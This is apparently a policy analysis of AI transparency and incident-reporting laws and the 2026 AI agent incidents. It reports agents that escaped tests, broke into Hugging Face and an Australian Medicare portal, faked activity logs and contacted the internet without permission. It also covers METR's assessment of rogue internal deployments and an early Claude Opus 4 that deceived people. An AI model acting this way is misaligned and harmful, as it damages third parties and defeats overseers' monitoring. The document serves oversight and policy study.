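| New York RAISE Act | Registration | State oversight office | All stages | By 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework and transparency reports | Public | All stages; release | From 1 January 2027 |
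| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident report | State oversight office | After an incident | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Duties similar to California's, plus an audit of safety practices | Public and state; independent auditor | All stages | From the start of 2027 |

The details for New York come from The Paypers, a trade publication. The state's new oversight office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT).

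Under SB 53, a large developer's safety framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a single incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the framework must also describe how the company protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. The transparency report describes a particular model's uses and restrictions and, for large developers, summarizes the risk assessments. Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use, and the law protects whistleblowers.

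Some of these duties address problems in the economic models. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which brings the law closer to Grossman's assumption that sellers cannot lie. It also requires large developers to say how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments, so readers no longer have to guess whether there was any outside testing.

But the law does not specify the tests. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes in an analysis that SB 53 sets no standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. A developer can therefore avoid an awkward result by choosing tests that are unlikely to produce one. Matthews and Postlewaite's problem is smaller than under a bare duty to publish results, because a large developer must at least describe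 its approach in public and can be fined for departing from it.

### The March finding under the new laws

Suppose the company in the hacking example tests its checkpoint on 1 March 2027 and releases the finished model on 1 July. Kolt and colleagues would have the company report the result to the government, and probably to rivals and experts, but they do not specify when. Ball and Kokotajlo would have it tell the public as soon as it saw the ability. None of the release reports in the table is due until 1 July, 122 days after the test.

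The European AI Office would then receive a detailed report, normally without redactions. California's officials would read the same summary as the public, and the company may have removed trade secrets or details that could help an attacker. The company must describe and justify these cuts as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Europe thus has a confidential channel for a model's test results, similar to the one Kolt and colleagues proposed, while California has one mainly for incidents and internal use of models.

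Legislators tied most of the duties in these laws to a model's release, so companies do not have to report every unfinished experiment. There is good reason not to require every score, since a checkpoint may fail a test that the final model passes, and a regulator has little use for results that go out of date within weeks. That reasoning is weaker for a result that crosses the company's own danger threshold, because such results should be rare and the company has already said that they matter.

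Objections about trade secrets and misuse are easier to answer when only a regulator reads the report. Counsel Stack's copy of the statute shows that California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a competitor or plaintiff cannot get one through a public records request. Officials may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The incident-reporting section contains no safe harbour against lawsuits over the incident.

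### What counts as an incident

New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and California within 15 days. How each law defines an incident probably matters more than this difference, because a law sets no deadline for events outside its definition.

SB 53 covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
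- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and the company discovers this on 1 March 2027, before anyone is hurt. The European Code lists the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and gives signatories five days to report it. In California the company need not file an incident report until the theft leads to death or injury. New York sets a shorter deadline but largely shares California's definitions, so it probably would not require a report before then either. SB 1047 would have required the company to report the theft within 72 hours if the theft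 demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A senior official at California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured. The clause on deception might have applied, since the agents faked parts of their activity logs and the test was meant to measure hacking. But the state would also have had to find that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

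A spokesperson for the office said SB 53 was not intended to make companies report every cybersecurity incident. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat how to sort incident reports as one of the main choices California faces in implementing the law. An office that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook a serious one, but reports of near misses are valuable because they reveal a weakness before it kills anyone. A state could ask for a short form on near misses and a full report only on serious events. California's form already covers little more than the date, a brief description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

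The case quickly changed the politics. In August OpenAI called for SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for behaviour that could breach other companies' systems (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to include a range of "loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The agencies' recommendations, published on 18 November, favour wider incident reporting (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026) but are not yet law.

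### What disclosure has produced

The longest-running measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities first published in October 2023. A developer scores one point for each of 100 facts it discloses about how it builds its model, what the model can do and how people use it. For the first edition, the researchers collected the information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and some companies disclosed facts they had not published before. In 2025 the researchers again collected the information for companies that did not submit a report.

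| Edition | Developers | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 |

Only part of the sharp fall in 2025 can reflect greater secrecy, because the researchers also changed many of the questions and added several companies. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and what happens after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers suggested that companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but see little benefit in ranking first. If so, unravelling stops well short of full disclosure.

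The index is an imperfect guide to what overseers need. A company can earn points for describing its data workers' pay and still say little about whether its model helps people make weapons. IBM's models were also not among the most capable. All three editions came out before SB 53 took effect, so they cannot show whether the law has made developers more open.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on whether they had publicly shown that they were keeping their commitments. On average, they earned a little over half the available points overall and 17 per cent for protecting model weights. A company with a low score may still protect its weights well and have good reasons to keep its defences secret, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

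Companies also control the timing and scope of voluntary reports. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. SB 53 removes much of this freedom for models above its threshold by requiring the report to be ready by launch.

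It is harder to establish whether companies keep to what they publish. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. Fortune reported that OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute shows one benefit of the law, since outsiders could judge the release against a published commitment. It also shows that whether a company appears to have complied can depend heavily on who interprets the commitment.

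A company that can be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is fairly small for these companies. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in that much in about 18 hours. Bad publicity or an attorney general's investigation is probably a stronger deterrent, but either depends on somebody noticing the violation.

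No official figures are available yet on incidents reported to California. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised summary by 1 January 2027, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* had listed no summary by August 2026. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

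A summary with no incidents would be hard to interpret because, as in Dye's model, officials cannot tell a company with nothing to report from one that is hiding something. California could reduce the ambiguity by requiring each large developer to state every quarter that it knows of no reportable incident. An employee who signed a false statement would take a personal risk that one who stayed silent would not. The Commerce Department's abandoned rule on training runs included a similar confirmation.

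The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a plausible reason to let companies choose their safety methods, but a less convincing reason to let them withhold basic facts, such as which dangerous abilities they tested for and whether they found them. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, California also still has to decide how detailed safety frameworks should be.

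### Can audits give the documents substance?

Critics of disclosure laws fear that companies will produce polished documents that change nothing. To address this, Illinois requires an independent third party to audit a developer's safety practices, which Dunne says no other American jurisdiction does.

An auditor can ask for the records behind a published claim. If a company promises in its framework that two teams will approve every release, the auditor can look for both approvals, but almost any test will satisfy a promise of "appropriate" testing. Compliance audits therefore give companies another reason to write vaguely, unless the law also specifies what they must promise. California's November recommendations would have the state set baseline standards for this purpose.

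Auditors also have a reason to please the companies that pay them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested the effect of this incentive in a two-year field experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were far less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

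AI safety is harder to measure than chimney smoke, so checking an auditor's work would take more skill. The experiment still gives states good reason to care about who selects and pays the auditor. California has passed a law that creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. New York is building a public alternative. The Paypers reports that a new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, will evaluate advanced models itself and help DIGIT review the frameworks that companies submit.

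### Three state laws or one federal law

Companies complain that they must follow different rules in each state. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, argues that these differences are costly and confusing, and that only a federal law overriding the state laws would solve the problem.

However, the three laws overlap a great deal. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the differences minor but meaningful and the convergence overwhelming. Where deadlines differ, a company can meet both by following the shorter one. For example, it can send California an incident report the same day it meets New York's 72-hour deadline. Compliance would be harder if officials in two states interpreted the same words differently, or if one state allowed a redaction that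 another rejected. That risk would grow if more states passed laws, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* mentions similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

California's Office of Emergency Services may recognise federal incident-reporting rules that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A company can then choose to follow the federal rules instead, but if it breaks them it also breaks California law. This would spare companies duplicate paperwork and keep a reporting requirement in place if the federal government dropped its rules.

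Republican senators proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate rejected it. That December, President Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had passed at least one fell from 39 to 29. Federal pressure may have discouraged some legislatures.

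The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill that appeared in June 2026, closely follows the state laws on frontier models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) explains that the bill would also override certain state laws on AI development for three years. Supporters of state laws could accept a federal statute more easily if its duties were at least as strong as those it replaced. A federal statute would be harder to undo than Biden's executive order was, but if it overrode the state laws and was then repealed, no reporting duty would remain until the states could act again.

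## Models used inside the company before release, 2025 and 2026

Most deadlines in the disclosure laws depend on when a model is released. By then, the company's staff may have worked with the model for weeks and may have used it to help build the next one.

### Why an internal model leaves few traces

While a model stays inside the company, outsiders know only what the company tells them or what leaks. The public learned of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in late March 2026, less than two weeks before its announcement, because Fortune read a draft of the announcement that the company had accidentally left accessible. Once a model is released, users complain about it, researchers and journalists test it, and rivals compare it with their own models, giving outsiders evidence that the developer does not control.

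Internal versions can also be more dangerous than the released product. Staff often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let a model read the company's private code, write experimental code or start training runs. Tests of the finished product do not cover what a model could do with those permissions. Government oversight starts earlier in other dangerous industries. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit their trial plans before they begin testing.

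Keeping a model in-house is clearly safer than releasing it if the danger is that a stranger will ask for help with a weapon. The users are employees whom the company can identify, and the company can log what they do and switch the model off. That is a reason to worry less about this stage, but keeping the model in-house does little about dangers that begin inside the company.

In January 2025, METR, an independent nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It argued that a test just before launch comes too late to prevent thieves from stealing the model, insiders from misusing it, or the model itself from pursuing goals nobody intended. In April, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, another independent testing organisation, added a political danger in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. A company whose AI systems speed up its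 own research could gain a great deal of economic power before anyone outside noticed. They also worried that models which secretly pursue their own goals could influence the design of their successors.

### Asking about a model nobody has heard of

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that regulators must know an internal model exists before they can ask about it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would have to know whom to ask. The bill's ban on deploying a noncompliant model applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody, so a company could use a powerful model internally for years without triggering the ban.

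Officials can more easily find out about unreleased models at the few companies known to be at the frontier. They can ask OpenAI or Google every month whether it has a new model, provided the law obliges the company to answer. Finding out is much harder when a company has never released anything. In both cases, a standing duty to report that a model exists would be more useful than a power to inspect models that officials have already found.

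### What the laws say about internal use

| Rule | What officials receive | What they do not receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The company's general safety framework; reports of serious incidents | The detailed model report, until the model goes on the market |
| California SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use; incident reports that mention any link to internal use | The test data and methods; a list of internal models |
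| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar summaries and incident reports; a register of large developers | The test data and methods; a list of internal models |

The European rules are the hardest to interpret. The AI Act covers a company that puts an AI system into service "for own use", but its duties on general-purpose models refer to placing them on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, connects the two by treating a model as on the market once the company builds it into a system that it puts into service. It exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The recital therefore favours applying those duties to systemic-risk models used internally. However, recitals only guide interpretation,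 and a company whose staff use the model only in San Francisco could argue that it has put nothing into service in Europe.

Even if the Act covers an internal model, the Commission would learn little about it. Companies that sign the Code must assess risks throughout a model's life, but while the model is internal they mainly submit a high-level description of their procedures. The Commission might therefore know a company's policy for testing hacking ability without knowing that its latest model had done alarmingly well on those tests.

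California's law is more explicit, requiring a large developer's published framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The company must also review its risk assessments before deciding to release a model or to use it "extensively internally". The law does not define "extensively". Presumably, ten researchers trying a model for a week would not count and the whole engineering department relying on it would, but a company could set the threshold almost anywhere in between.

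Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they propose. These summaries are the law's main source of information about unreleased models, but they can arrive after a model's release. For example, if summaries are due on 1 January and 1 April and staff begin using a new model on 2 January, the company could release it on 13 February, before the state receives the summary.

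The summaries also leave out the underlying results, and the law provides no independent way to check them. An official who reads that a company "assessed the risk of oversight failure and found it low" cannot tell whether the assessment took an afternoon or a month.

Another weakness is that internal models change all the time. Staff may train one further on the company's own code, give it new tools or connect it to other models. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the company decides which changes are large enough to require new disclosures. If a model improved at some task by half a per cent a day, no single day's change would look important, but after 90 days it would be about 57 per cent better. The European Code also relies on the company's judgement, since it calls for an update when the company has reason to think changes have "materially undermined" its earlier safety case. A better rule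 would measure the total change since the last report.

Large developers will have to identify themselves in New York's register, which will help overseers know whom to ask. But the register will list companies, not their internal models, and the law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

No federal law fills these gaps. CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explained in September 2026 that a company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if nobody has lost data, money or anything else that existing laws protect. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that the bills before Congress still had not become law in late November. One draft bill could reduce what states learn. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, citing Politico, reports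 that Anthropic's proposal would override state rules on public risk disclosures and incident reports, and have companies report critical incidents to the Commerce Department instead. The wording would determine whether it also ended California's confidential summaries.

### How long outsiders wait

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document about the model's abilities and safety tests. System cards rarely include the date when staff began using the model.

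| Model | First internal use | First known outside test | Announcement | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | No date | Before release, no date (Apollo Research) | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | No date | Some weeks before release (METR) | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | During its own development, no date | No date | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 |
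| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | By March 2026 (METR) | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026, to selected organisations |

The delay can be calculated for only one of the four models, Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had it for 42 days before its announcement and used it for real work. According to gentic.news, Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, and the median respondent estimated that the model multiplied their output by about four. People are poor judges of this. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Still, the poll leaves little doubt that staff used the model widely.

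The true head start was longer than 42 days, because developers can test checkpoints during training. Outsiders cannot calculate this minimum for the other three models. A company could give the missing dates in one line of each system card, and a rival would probably gain little from them after release.

Opus 4 shows why the date of internal use matters. Apollo tested an early version and advised Anthropic not to deploy it "either internally or externally" because it found that the model deceived people so readily. Anthropic reported that further training largely fixed the problem. But the public read the warning only when the finished model came out, and could not tell whether any staff had already used the early version for their work.

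Even if outsiders get each model only six weeks after staff do, the public can remain permanently behind, because staff may already be using the next model by the time outsiders have examined the last one. This weakens the objection that a special report on an unreleased model would be out of date almost at once because outsiders soon get the model anyway. A company may also decide never to release its best model, in which case the delay would not end.

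### METR's look inside four companies

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tried to examine internal models without waiting for a launch. The report covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. All four took part voluntarily.

According to URIBurner's summary of the findings, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and answered a detailed questionnaire. METR could also read the models' visible reasoning. The companies also let METR review non-public evidence about how they controlled their agents, according to METR's announcement, which is reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

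METR asked whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the company that made them. It divided the question into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's controls would allow it). Its main concern was a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on a company's computers without the company's knowledge or permission.

According to URIBurner, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to take them much further. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that agents were doing significant engineering work at the companies. This helps explain the finding, since agents need access to real systems to do such work.

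The word "plausibly" makes the conclusion weaker than a report that METR had observed an agent doing this. But no outsider could have reached it from released models alone, because it depends on the permissions and monitoring inside each company. The companies may not have known it either, because each could examine its own agents but not compare them with those of three rivals.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies kept some control over what readers learned because they could approve which non-public evidence METR published. METR states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. Readers have to trust METR on this, though such a statement is much more useful than unmarked cuts. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access to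 models and free use of them.

METR published the report on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment ended. An overseer who depended on the public version would have been about two months behind, and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in the meantime. The companies got the information sooner through their private reports. If METR's report had been compulsory, a regulator could have received a private report when the companies did.

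For this kind of risk, METR considers repeated assessments of whole companies much more promising than a separate assessment of each model at release. This seems right for agents that work inside a company, because what they can do depends on their permissions and on who is watching them, and the company can change both at any time without releasing anything.

### AI that helps to build AI

Outsiders know least about internal use when the job is AI research. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay, that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI systems speed up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies. For example, a benchmark that tests whether a model writes good code cannot show whether a laboratory's next model will arrive three months early because of it.

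Anthropic gave its most specific figure in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. As of August, it said, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, meaning that Claude carries out the work under human supervision. The figure was less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to rate the work. Nobody outside the company is known to have checked the figure. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, but published that review in May, before the figure appeared.

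Two companies could report very different shares for the same work. Suppose a laboratory has 100 projects. Claude leads 26 that would each take a person an hour, and people lead the other 74, which take ten hours each. Claude leads 26 per cent of the projects but only 3.4 per cent of the hours (26 of 766). If Claude's projects used most of the computing power, its share measured by computing power would be much larger.

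A model that rates the work may also rate itself too high or too low. Outside experts could check this with fairly little work by rating a random sample. If they rated 200 pieces of work and the true share was 26 per cent, their estimate would normally fall within about six percentage points of it. They would need access to the company's records, which would be harder to get.

Anthropic chose to publish the number, so it must have seen some value in doing so. A rival with a higher figure might prefer not to publish it, and no law requires it to.

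### The proposal to make automated research reportable

In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the proposal in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with developers. The group had described such a requirement in detail two months earlier in its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026).

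The August blueprint would cover companies that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike California's revenue test, this spending test would include a well-funded company with no product. Its definition of "deployment" would include internal use.

Each company would file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. This arrangement is based on the system under which American public companies report to investors. The main measure would be the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI work in each of several categories of research. Companies could add their own estimates, such as the hours of researchers' time that AI had replaced, but only as a supplement, because these are hard to audit.

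Companies would also have to report what share of the AI's output a person examined, and whether people could and did step in before the output went into wider use. Supervisors would need enough time and information to judge the output. Suppose agents produce 5,000 changes to a company's code each day, and 20 engineers each spend eight hours reviewing them, at ten minutes per change. They can examine 960, or about 19 per cent. If the company claims to review everything, its engineers are either spending about two minutes on each change or letting another AI system do the reviewing.

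The case for singling out AI research is that automating it could speed up every other danger, perhaps faster than officials can revise their rules. Human oversight also tends to shrink as automation grows, so reporting will be harder to set up later. Neither developers nor officials know whether automated research will accelerate sharply or stall. Disclosure cannot settle that immediately, but comparable quarterly figures would let officials see which is happening.

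The obvious objection is that the filings would contain trade secrets, since a rival could use a breakdown of computing power by type of research to see which research a laboratory is prioritizing. The blueprint would therefore keep the filings secret and publish summaries covering only safety, testing and oversight. The filings could still be stolen, as could the reports on training runs.

Autonomous work is also difficult to define. A company could assign a nominal supervisor to each group of agents and call the result human-led. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that a badly drawn boundary can burden ordinary research or leave a loophole. Computing power is easier to audit than a judgment about who led a project, but it does not measure importance, since an agent that finds a better training method in an hour matters more than a thousand agents rerunning old tests for a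 week.

The four-day rule has a similar weakness. Anthropic's reported rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent took six months, or a little over four points a month if steady. A company could treat each month's rise as immaterial and wait for the quarterly report. A fixed trigger, such as a rise of ten points since the last filing, would prevent this.

Officials also need a way to check what companies tell them. The blueprint would require companies to keep records and let the government examine them. It would penalize knowingly false statements but not truthful disclosures. The burden looks tolerable for the few companies involved, since they must already track their computing power to manage it, and Anthropic has built its own index. Most of the cost would probably fall on the government, which would have to hire people who can understand the filings. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing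 for Automated AI R&D*, which also calls for transparency about automated research, proposes giving CAISI at least $84 million a year.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations want more than reports. Their letter to Senate leaders on 16 September called for more examination of models before companies deploy them, internally as well as externally. Examiners would know roughly when to examine a model before its release, but internal use may have no clear starting point, because a model can go from a few researchers' experiment to something the whole company relies on without anyone making a formal decision. Lawmakers would have to create a starting point, for example by requiring an examination before a model may start training runs or change the company's main code without a person's approval.

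## The agent incidents of 2026: who learned what, and when

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several developers admitted that their AI agents had entered or altered other organisations' systems during training or testing. Some of the agents ran on internal models that no outsider could examine. The dates of these incidents are some of the best evidence of how the people affected learn about an incident from a developer.

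Outsiders may hear about an incident late for two reasons. The developer may not have noticed what its agents did, in which case it has nothing to report and only better monitoring would help. Or it may have noticed and kept the information private, in which case a duty to report would help.

| Incident | Event | Discovery by developer | Notice to victim or government | Public disclosure | Event to discovery | Discovery to first report |
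|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days | Same day |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | By 24 September | 54 days | 30 days |
| OpenAI agents, German wiki | Earlier in 2026, no date | No date | No date | 4 September by researchers; 5 September by OpenAI | Unknown | Weeks, according to staff |
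| Six smaller OpenAI cases | From October 2025, mostly undated | 25 May to 9 August | No date | 16 September | Mostly unknown | 38 to 114 days |
| OpenAI models in outside tests | No date | No date | No date | 4 August | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic models in tests | From April | No date | No date | 30 July | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google case | May | No date | No date | September, after a press report | Unknown | Unknown |

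Without the date of discovery, an outsider can conclude little from the last three rows. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April. If the first breach was in April, Anthropic disclosed it 91 to 120 days later, but it may have learned of the breach soon after it happened or shortly before disclosing it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* also names Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among companies that reported such incidents months late.

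The table cannot show how common these incidents are, because it leaves out any that nobody found or disclosed. It probably also makes detection look faster than it is. If ten incidents happened on 1 June, and developers found five of them after ten days and the other five after 200, a list made in September would include only the first five. The average detection delay on that list would be ten days instead of the true 105. OpenAI accounts for most of the rows, possibly only because it searched harder or journalists watched it more closely.

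Many of the incidents also happened in tests that deliberately removed safeguards. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how readily a model would break into infrastructure during the same kind of hacking test. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The figure is OpenAI's own and covers one kind of test, but it is a good reason not to treat the table as a guide to how released products behave.

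### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Nine days passed between the start of the attack and the day OpenAI traced it to its own agents. But some of its staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes three warnings:

- Around 26 May, 46 days before the attack, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission.
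- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They shut the service down that day and told its supplier about the flaw the next.

The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), what the team saw in late May did not reach the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July.

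Individual employees knew some of the facts, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not put them together, so "the developer did not know" does not fully describe this case. OpenAI has since promised rules on which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause or end a test.

If a reporting deadline starts when a company "discovers" an incident, and discovery means the day senior managers understand what happened, then companies with worse internal communication get longer to report. The deadline could instead start when anyone on the safety or security staff has good reason to suspect an incident. That would produce more false alarms, but a company could withdraw a mistaken report with a one-sentence notice.

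Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alarm about agents inside OpenAI's network, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July OpenAI warned Hugging Face about some stolen login details it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them. Hugging Face had also found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail is that OpenAI found out it was responsible by trying to help. OpenAI made its first public statement on 21 July.

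Once OpenAI knew, it told the victim the same day and the public the day after. A reporting deadline could not have sped this up much, but better monitoring might have let OpenAI find out sooner. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but an attack is easier to catch when one already knows what it looked like. The alarms of 27 June and 5 July also show that an alert is of little use if the person who receives it does not see why it matters.

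Outsiders have checked only part of this history. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had requested the analysis and asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That week includes the attack, but not the three warnings or the days in which OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. The public has mainly OpenAI's word for who knew what, and when. OpenAI's account includes a good deal that embarrasses the company, which makes it more credible.

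### Eighty-four days in the Medicare case

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching Australian medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

*When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) divides the delay into the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the break-in and the 30 more before it told anyone in the Australian government. (In Australian time the break-in happened early on 19 June, which makes the total 83 days instead of 84.) OpenAI found the incident only when it reviewed old records of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had not noticed the break-in, whereas Hugging Face had detected its own intruder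 within days. The Australians therefore depended much more on the developer to tell them.

During the 30 days, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, travelled to California to meet OpenAI's Sam Altman and other technology leaders, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* reports. They discussed working together on advanced models. There is no public evidence that Altman knew about the breach by then, but OpenAI had known for about three weeks. The Australian government learned of it about a week after the meeting.

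Services Australia then took almost 36 hours to see OpenAI's message, which had gone to an inbox for security tips from the public. ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the agency's response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released on 23 November at a senator's request. Services Australia staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 35 days after OpenAI learned of a way into it. During that time, someone with worse intentions could have found the same way in.

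The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute, whose job is to understand such events, heard about the incident only on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email. A minister's adviser suggested briefing the institute because "we will get asked when they were advised". Services Australia had classed the incident as low impact, which was reasonable for a leak of general statistics but overlooked the most important fact, that an AI agent had broken into a government server without anyone asking it to. OpenAI's staff had made a similar judgment on 27 June, when they decided the test could continue. Staff at both organisations ranked the event by its immediate damage and so passed on too little about the agent's behaviour.

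The public found out by 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable in a speech to the United Nations. The two weeks between OpenAI's email and the public disclosure are easier to defend than the 30 days before the email. For the first five days the flaw was still open, and publishing it would have invited attacks. After that, the delay was partly political. In the emails, officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A law requiring companies to report to the government does not ensure that the government will tell the public.

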